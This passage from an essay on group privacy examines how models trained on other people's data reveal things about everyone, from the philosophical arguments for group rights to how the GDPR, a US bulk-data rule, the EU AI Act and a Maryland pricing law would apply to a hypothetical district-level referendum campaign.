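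This is plausible for a religious congregation or a family with a hereditary disease, where the group's reputation follows its members. It is much less plausible for a customer segment that a marketing department has just created, because such a group has no identity apart from the profile. Taylor and colleagues note that people in these groups often wish that nobody had formed the group. It would be odd to give a group a right not to exist, but each person in it can have an interest in not being sorted. For most algorithmic groups, then, it seems enough to say that a group has rights because its members do.

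The Italian legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero puts less weight on the group's identity. In *Personal data for decisional purposes in the age of analytics* (2016), he describes a "collective dimension" of data protection that guards groups against discriminatory and invasive uses of data. It concerns an interest that many people share, whether or not they have met, and he asks who should represent that interest.

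### The argument from spillovers

A further argument does not depend on what a group is. It starts from the way behavioral models work:

1. Some people disclose both ordinary data, such as what they buy, and a sensitive trait, such as a pregnancy.
2. A company uses their records to train a model that links the two.
3. The company applies the model to someone who disclosed only the ordinary data, and infers the trait.
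4. The people in the training data could consent only for themselves, so their consent does not cover this use.
5. The person in step 3 can refuse to disclose the trait, but the refusal does not prevent the inference.

If all five steps hold, people's individual choices about their own sensitive data, even taken together, do not control what the company can infer. Adding noise to the training data would not help much either.

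The German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff has developed this argument furthest. In *Predictive Privacy* (2022), he argues that a minority's willingness to disclose information determines what a company can find out about almost everybody. If only 2% of Facebook's two billion users state their sexual orientation, the company has 40 million examples from which to guess everyone else's. The Swiss payment study needed only about 2,000 diaries for its rough guesses about cardholders.

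Mühlhoff says that someone violates a person's or group's "predictive privacy" by predicting sensitive information about them without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. Even a wrong prediction can be a violation, which is sensible because it can do as much harm as a correct one.

He contrasts prediction with two older threats. One is the theft of records, which better security can prevent. The other is re-identifying people in supposedly anonymous data, which better anonymization makes harder. Prediction doesn't require stolen records or names in the training data, and once a company has a model, applying it to another million people costs almost nothing. *Predictive analytics and the collective dimensions of data protection* (2024) calls the resulting advantage "prediction power."

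The fifth step is the weakest, because a person who pays cash and stays off social media is hard to score. But few people can live that way, and most don't know which of their ordinary records reveal something sensitive.

The argument also applies to practices that nearly everyone welcomes. Results from volunteers in a medical trial indicate how a treatment will probably affect patients who neither took part in the study nor consented to it. A spillover is therefore not wrong in itself. Individual consent is a poor way to distinguish harmful spillovers from useful ones, so another criterion is needed.

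Mühlhoff concludes that individuals should not be entirely free to decide what they disclose to data companies, because disclosure can harm others. This seems to put the burden on the wrong party, since one person withholding their record would have made no noticeable difference to the Dutch births model. Restricting the company that pools the records would achieve more, and Mühlhoff also proposes this, even for anonymized data.

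The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen reached a related conclusion in a 2021 article, *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*. She distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the "horizontal" relations between that person and others who share some feature with her. Privacy law mostly deals with the vertical relation, but much of the value of data comes from the horizontal ones. A record that one woman bought folic acid is useful to a retailer mainly because the retailer knows what other buyers did next. Viljoen argues that paying people for their data or giving each of them more control over it would not settle conflicts between people related in this way. She wants institutions that let the people affected decide together what data to collect and for what purpose.

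### Why the price of data can be too low

The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues modeled the spillover argument mathematically in 2019. In their model, a company buys data from people whose characteristics are correlated, so each person's data reveals something about the others. The more the company already knows about a person from other people's data, the less it has to pay that person.

Suppose Ann's and Ben's values of a trait have a correlation of 0.9. If Ann sells her data to a company, it can explain 0.9² = 81% of the variation in Ben's trait. Each of them would lose $100 from being fully known, and losses rise in proportion to what the company knows. If Ben expects Ann to sell, he will lose $81 even if he refuses to sell, and selling would add only $19 to that loss, so he should accept any offer above $19. The same is true for Ann if she expects Ben to sell.

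| | Ann | Ben | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from being fully known | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Loss if only the other person sells | $81 | $81 | – |
| Lowest price each will accept if the other sells | $19 | $19 | $38 |
| Value of the data to the company | $60 | $60 | $120 |

The company can pay just over $38 for something worth $120 to it, while the sellers lose $200. Ann and Ben would be better off if both refused, but neither gains much by refusing alone. A sale at a low price is therefore weak evidence that people do not care about their privacy.

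A low price does not always mean that the trade is harmful. If Ann and Ben each valued their privacy at only $50, their combined loss of $100 would be less than the company's gain, though they would still receive too small a share of that gain. Which case is more common depends on how much people value their privacy, which the model does not estimate. The model does show why paying people for data one by one would not solve the problem, and why Ann and Ben would have to bargain together.

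### An expert panel on predictions about outsiders

Specialists in data protection have mostly left such spillovers out of their measurements. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, asked 13 experts to score statements about how to measure privacy in synthetic data. The scoring took place in three rounds during 2024. One statement was that only people in the original dataset can suffer a meaningful disclosure of their traits, and that penalizing accurate predictions about anyone else, termed group privacy, "requires a broader ethical framework." Eleven experts agreed, ten of them strongly. One disagreed and one was neutral.

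The panel's approach subtracts a model's accuracy on people outside the original data from its accuracy on people in it. Suppose a model trained on a hospital's synthetic records correctly predicts a diagnosis for 85% of the patients in the original data and for 80% of similar patients elsewhere. The panel would attribute only the difference of five percentage points to disclosure, and the rest to general knowledge.

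The vote does not show that the panel supports group rights. A supporter of group privacy could agree with the statement because it calls for more ethics, and a skeptic because it keeps the idea out of the measurements. Pilgram and colleagues also chose the panel for its technical expertise and did not include ethicists or patients' representatives. The vote is good evidence that specialists do not expect their tools to deal with predictions about outsiders, but weak evidence about whether those predictions wrong anyone.

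### Objections and replies

Many lawyers and philosophers hold that only persons can have rights, and that "group rights" is shorthand for the rights of a group's members. Floridi replies that a nation has a right to self-determination that no citizen has alone. His example shows that group rights make sense, but it doesn't show that a customer segment has any.

The philosopher Joseph Raz suggested a more useful test in his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*. A group has a right when its members share an interest in some public good, and their combined interests justify imposing a duty on others even though no single member's interest would. For example, one woman's wish that a retailer not predict her pregnancy may be too weak a reason to stop it from training a model on millions of purchases, but the same wish shared by all its pregnant customers may be strong enough. Raz's test does not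 require the group to have a mind or an identity of its own.

The objection that algorithmic groups have no spokesman is harder to answer. After the Strava map, the Pentagon could speak for its soldiers, and said it was looking at new training and policies. But people whom a model classifies as likely defaulters do not know they are in a group. Taylor and colleagues add that one person may belong to a thousand such groups, that membership can change in a split second, and that members may want different things. One man whom a news site treats as a conservative sports fan may like the articles it picks for him, while another may want no personalized news.

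Class actions offer a partial reply. Floridi mentions a settlement for people who bought certain clothes dryers between 2002 and 2011. The buyers had never met, but their shared complaint was enough to define the group, and lawyers could represent it. Mantelero's *From Group Privacy to Collective Privacy* proposes legal representation for collective interests, mandatory assessments of a project's various effects, and a larger role for data protection authorities. An authority that can investigate without a complaint can act even when victims don't know they have been harmed. But such remedies give duties to companies and powers to regulators, so they would work equally well if the group had no rights.

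Others object that discrimination law already deals with the harm, which is partly true. An employer who rejects women because a model marks them as likely to become pregnant may well be breaking such a law. But Mittelstadt points out that the groups algorithms create may not match the classes that privacy and discrimination law protect. For example, a lender might turn down rural men with little education, or people who shop late at night. Discrimination law also deals mainly with how an organization treats people, and less with whether it should have sorted them at all.

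The reply raises a problem, because most sorting is harmless or even fair. Insurers charge reckless drivers more, and few people think reckless drivers need protection as a group. Anyone who wants to go beyond the existing protected classes has to explain which other groupings are wrong. Mühlhoff's definition only partly answers this, because it doesn't specify which information is sensitive or when unequal treatment is unfair.

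The last worry is that a group could block research that would help it. If every person with a rare disease had a veto, one refusal could stop a study that thousands want. Few of the proposals would give every member a veto. Mittelstadt treats group privacy as a third interest, to be balanced against individual privacy and the social, commercial and scientific benefits of analyzing data. Norway's data protection authority balanced interests in a similar way, without relying on a theory of group rights, when it banned the first plan for payment records but was open to one that kept far less data.

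Even without a veto, a representative can get the balance wrong. Family doctors' organizations in effect spoke for patients when they objected to Foresight, the English health model, but nobody knows how many patients would have wanted the project to continue. Groups can also use privacy against their own members, as when the privacy of the home hides domestic abuse. Taylor and colleagues therefore want group privacy to supplement individual rights, not replace them. They also warn that authorities might assess risks only for the population as a whole and then claim to have respected everyone's rights.

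### Persuading everyone at once

Several of the arguments above do not apply when a government or company shows the same message to a whole population, because it does not single out any group. Bloustein's argument is about people who confide in one another. Mühlhoff's definition requires a prediction of sensitive information and the possibility of unequal treatment, and a uniform message involves neither. This is a serious gap, because persuasion often needs little personal data, as the large British chatbot study found.

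The spillover argument does apply, because the British chatbots became more persuasive when a model trained on other people's conversations chose their replies. But a new user, unlike the target of a prediction, could refuse to talk to the chatbot. Being able to refuse protects people much less if the persuasion is secret, as it was in the eight-week chatbot experiment.

People can be influenced without a conversation they could refuse. In *Group Privacy*, Linnet Taylor describes a project in the Dutch city of Eindhoven that used scents, lights and colors to influence people's behavior in busy nightlife streets. The city did not need to know who anyone was, because anyone who went out there was in the target group. *A Theory of Group Privacy* argues that targeting people through their group affiliations can impair their autonomy even if they stay anonymous. This concern also applies to a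 whole population. But election posters and ordinary advertisements also try to change what people do. The argument therefore needs a further test of which influence is wrong, such as whether it is hidden or relies on false claims, and that test would have little to do with privacy.

The harm in a manipulated election is to the voters' ability to govern themselves. One could also say that manipulating voters violates their nation's identity as a group, and a nation fits Floridi's theory better than a customer segment does. But calling the harm a loss of privacy doesn't make it clearer who should prevent it or how.

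Viljoen's argument extends most easily to mass persuasion, because it concerns who decides how an organization may use what it learns from a population. Acemoglu's argument extends only in part. People who sell their conversations to a chatbot company will ignore the effect on everyone the chatbot later persuades, so the price will again be too low, but Acemoglu's model alone does not show whether that effect is harmful.

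Unlike most algorithmic groups, a whole population also has a government that can represent it. A legislature could decide whether companies may use conversation records to train persuasive chatbots. But this doesn't help when the government itself is trying to persuade people. Taylor and colleagues report that in cases about state mass surveillance, many courts have let organizations sue on behalf of the general interest, without requiring them to identify a particular victim. A similar rule for covert persuasion would let a civil liberties group challenge a government campaign even if no citizen could prove that it had changed their mind.

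## Laws that regulate bulk data or its uses

Most data protection laws apply only to information about identifiable people. The best-known, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), excludes anonymous data. A few newer laws regulate the quantity of data or how companies use it, and these come closer to regulating population models themselves.

### Anonymous data in European law

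Under the GDPR, data is personal if someone could link it to a person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost and the available technology. Data is still personal after names are replaced with codes if the data holder can reverse the codes. Location traces without names are usually personal data too, since a few points can single out most people.

A company needs a legal ground to anonymize personal data. Once the data is anonymous, the GDPR does not stop the company from keeping it forever, selling it or training a model on it. A separate test applies to the model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took the view that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about the people it was trained on is insignificant. A mobility model that has memorized trips might fail this test,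 while one that has learned only general patterns would pass, however well it predicts the behavior of everyone else.

The GDPR applies again when a company uses the model on an identifiable customer, because the customer's records and the resulting prediction are both personal data. The customer can ask to see the prediction and stop the company from using it for direct marketing. But a forecast of how a city will respond to a message isn't about any identifiable person, so nobody can object to it under these rules.

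In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to narrow the definition of personal data. Under the proposal, if a bank gave a marketing company payment histories with codes in place of names and kept the key, the histories would not be personal data for the marketing company unless it had a realistic way to identify the customers. More companies could then have trained models on detailed histories without following the GDPR. In February, EDPB and EDPS (2026), the second being the regulator for the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change, saying it significantly narrowed the definition and went against the case law of the EU's top court. But that court had ruled in 2025 that coded data might not be personal for a recipient who cannot undo the coding, so the proposal may have changed less than the regulators feared.

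The member states' compromise text of May 21 deleted the proposed new definition of personal data, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposes changing the definition, Tar reported on July 1 in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026). Governments had still not reached a consensus by then. With or without the change, the GDPR would not cover data that is anonymous to everyone.

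### The American rule on bulk data

The United States took a different approach in a Justice Department rule that came into force on April 8, 2025. It limits deals that give "countries of concern" access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and the rule also covers companies and people tied to them. It applies even if the data is anonymized or encrypted. A Justice Department fact sheet gives the thresholds, which count all the data involved over 12 months:

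| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Three other kinds of molecular data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as facial images | 1,000 people |
| Precise locations (within 1,000 meters) | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records, including payment histories | 10,000 people |
| Certain identifiers, such as Social Security numbers linked to other data | 100,000 people |

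The rule covers a dataset that mixes types of data once it reaches the lowest threshold for any type in it. Above these thresholds, the rule bans data brokers from selling to the six countries. It allows contracts with suppliers, employees and investors from those countries if the American company takes prescribed security measures. An American who sells such data to a buyer elsewhere must have the buyer promise not to pass it on to any of the six.

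The Justice Department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) lists espionage, blackmail and the suppression of dissidents among its reasons for restricting access to data, and warns that foreign governments could use molecular data to train military AI. It also cites a 2020 intelligence assessment that personal data and AI would let China automatically pick out individuals and groups abroad for propaganda or censorship. It includes anonymized data mainly because a foreign government may be able to identify the people in it.

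The department set the thresholds partly because small samples can reveal a lot about a whole population, and it argues that a sample of 10% or less can be enough. That is true but greatly understates the problem, since accuracy depends on the number of people sampled and hardly at all on their share of the population. Under this rule, a broker could sell a Chinese company the anonymized payment histories of 9,000 Americans. If those people were a random sample, their histories would typically show how common a habit is to within 0.4 percentage points. Brokers' data is rarely a random sample, but the thresholds still do more to stop foreign governments from building files on many people than to stop them from learning about the public.

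The rule has a similar gap for trained models. In one of its official examples, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions*, the American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health data. Licensing the chatbot to the parent company is illegal because it can reproduce the training data. In another example, a gambling company uses an algorithm to find impulsive users for targeted advertising, and the violation again depends on the algorithm revealing the underlying data. By this reasoning, the rule would not cover a model that could recognize impulsive people without revealing anyone's records, though a propagandist may want that ability most.

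Still, unlike the GDPR, the rule treats a large dataset as a capability. The Justice Department's *Data Security* describes the program as "effectively export controls," the kind of restriction governments place on weapons technology. The concern is who has the data, so an American company can buy the same file without triggering the rule, and official activities of the US government are exempt. There is a reasonable case for this distinction, since American courts and voters have some control over their own government and none over China's. But a domestic government could also use such data to intimidate journalists or curb political opposition, two of the dangers the department lists.

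According to *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026), a civil fine under the rule can reach $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The three lawyers call enforcement "active," but the cases they describe are all private lawsuits. The Justice Department is not publicly known to have punished anyone under the rule.

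The private suits rely on federal wiretap law because the bulk data rule does not let individuals sue. Wiretap law allows a company to intercept a communication if one party consents, unless the company does so to commit a crime or other wrong. The plaintiffs argue that breaking the bulk data rule is such a wrong. On June 16, 2026, a judge in Illinois let a case against the advertising company Index Exchange continue, without deciding whether the company had broken the law. Law360's *Ad Seller Can't Shake Wiretap Suit Over Temu Data Transfers* reports that the judge found it plausible that sending Americans' data to Temu, a Chinese online retailer, broke the bulk data rule.

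### Joining federal records at home

On March 20, 2025, less than three weeks before the bulk data rule took effect, a US executive order directed agencies to give designated officials access to all unclassified records and to share and consolidate them across agencies. It also sought data from state programs that receive federal money. The stated aim was to find waste and fraud that no agency could detect alone. For example, comparing death records with a list of pensioners can reveal payments to dead people. Such checks are useful, and they require records that identify people.

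Critics fear that the government will use the joined records for other purposes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, calls the use of Social Security data to screen voters "mission creep." Norway's data protection authority went further and objected to the state holding records of everyone's purchases at all.

American courts have mostly considered the narrower question of whether particular officials may see particular records. Several rulings favored the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team first led by Elon Musk. The Supreme Court voted 6–3 to let it see Social Security records, according to The Blaze's *Supreme Court hands DOGE and Trump two big victories*. An appeals court lifted limits on its access to data at several other agencies (Fox News' *DOGE scores win on appeal as court rejects labor union challenge*). In a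 case about Treasury payment systems, a judge ruled that the data had never left the agency, because the DOGE members who saw it were Treasury employees. ACLJ's *Victory for President Trump’s DOGE*, from a legal group that supported the government, calls this distinction crucial. A government might therefore get around limits on sharing between agencies by having each agency hire members of the same team.

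The government's biggest loss concerns SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system for checking immigration status. The administration expanded it with Social Security data so that states could check the citizenship of voters in bulk. On June 22, 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the expanded system violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make decisions (Bloomberg Law, *Trump's Voter Info Centralization Blocked as Privacy Breach*, 2026). In July, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) added that DHS's own records showed the department had recognized that the system did not comply with the Privacy Act. The expansion followed from a separate executive order on elections, so the case does not decide whether the March 20 order is legal.

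Joining the records had also produced errors. In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged had already proved their citizenship, according to The Washington Times (2026). These errors occurred even though SAVE looks up a fact rather than predicting one. Judge Sooknanan cited evidence that officials had canceled some valid registrations when voters did not answer follow-up questions.

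An appeals court refused, 2–1, to suspend the ruling but agreed to speed up the appeal (Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid*). On September 8, DHS (2026) asked the Supreme Court to intervene. It argued that the voting and privacy groups had no standing to sue and that SAVE handles more than a million requests a day, including checks on eligibility for public benefits. The order against the expanded system was still in effect when DHS filed.

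The Privacy Act only weakly limits population models. An agency must give at least 30 days' notice and take comments before it adopts a new routine use for records, which can delay a project but does not forbid it. The Act protects records that an agency looks up by name or number, so a statistical model built from those records would be largely outside it if nobody could retrieve a person's file from the model.

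### Bans on particular uses

A law can instead prohibit certain uses of a model, whatever data it was trained on. The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems and social scoring since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, but these bans still apply.

The ban on manipulation has four main conditions:

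1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort behavior by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

The Act protects groups as well as individuals, so a regulator can enforce it without first deciding whether groups have privacy rights. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also applies only when the harm is significant.

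Facebook's voting message would meet neither of the first two conditions, since it openly encouraged people to vote. The secretly persuasive chatbot in the eight-week experiment is a closer case. Its hidden instructions could well count as manipulative, but it is hard to see how slightly changing someone's opinion about basic income causes significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions harm to health and finances in particular, and a changed vote is neither kind of harm. The preamble also states that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

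The Act deals with elections mainly by classifying systems meant to influence votes as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. It leaves out tools that only help organize a campaign and whose output voters never see directly, so a model that advises staff on where to send leaflets might escape these duties. The amendment has postponed the duties to December 2027. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the new timetable as the agreement's most immediate consequence.

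Social scoring means rating people over time by their social behavior or by their known, inferred or predicted characteristics. The AI Act bans it if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior. A landlord who rejected tenants because of a score based on their grocery shopping would probably break the law. A bank could probably still refuse a loan because of the applicant's payment history, which is related to lending.

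This ban would not have covered much of what happened in Xinjiang and Zhengzhou, even if both places were in Europe. The Act does not treat software that only follows rules written by people as AI, and many of the Xinjiang platform's flags came from such rules. It also exempts systems used exclusively for national security. The ban applies only when a score leads to bad treatment, so it does not cover using a score to decide who gets which message.

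Maryland's Protection From Predatory Pricing Act is narrower still, but much easier to apply. Since October 1, 2026, it has prohibited grocery delivery services and food stores of at least 15,000 square feet from using a consumer's personal data to charge that person more, whether the seller collected the data or bought it (DLA Piper, 2026). Training a pricing model on other people's anonymized records does not exempt a store, because it still has to use the customer's own data to set a personal price. The law also doesn't require proof that the price impaired the customer's judgment.

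The law has exceptions, including one for consumers who consent, and covers only higher prices (Inside Privacy's *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized Food Pricing* (2026)). A store that wants loyal customers to pay $5 for coffee and bargain hunters to pay $4 cannot legally set the usual price at $4 and charge loyal customers an extra dollar. It can probably get the same result legally by raising the usual price to $5 and sending bargain hunters a $1 coupon. Consumers cannot sue under the Act, and the attorney general must give a business 45 days to fix a violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food Sector Personalized Pricing Law* (2026).

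### One campaign under each kind of law

In a hypothetical case, a company lawfully obtains anonymized payment and location records and uses them to train a model that does not reveal any of them. Before a referendum, the model forecasts which of 20 messages will win the most votes in each district. The company then puts each district's best message on billboards and in leaflets sent to every home there. The messages are truthful and name their sponsor.

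| Law | Regulates | Effect on this campaign |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data about identifiable people | None |
| US bulk data rule | Amount of data and who receives it | None, unless the records go to a country of concern |
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | Harmful techniques | None, because the messages are open and truthful |
| Maryland law | Personalized food prices | None |

If the company instead sent messages to named voters based on their predicted views, the GDPR would apply, and the voters could object. EU rules on political advertising also restrict online targeting that uses personal data. The company could avoid both sets of rules by targeting whole districts. Stronger anonymization would not prevent district-level targeting, and neither would adding the kind of noise that the Commerce Department has banned from its statistics.

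A limit on volume would stop the campaign only if it applied at home and was very strict. A cap of 100,000 people would have left the Dutch births model almost as accurate. A cap of 10,000 would do more damage to models that learn from millions of shops, such as Visa's, but would still allow good estimates of national opinion. It would also block medical and economic research that needs data on more people. Lawmakers could exempt such research, but they would then be regulating use as well as volume.

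The ban on manipulation could apply if the messages were false or hid their purpose, but a violation would be hard to prove. If the campaign were only as effective as Facebook's first voting message, nobody could tell whose vote it had changed, and detecting any effect would take an experiment on hundreds of thousands of people. The company might have run such an experiment to choose its messages, so a regulator would need the power to demand the results.
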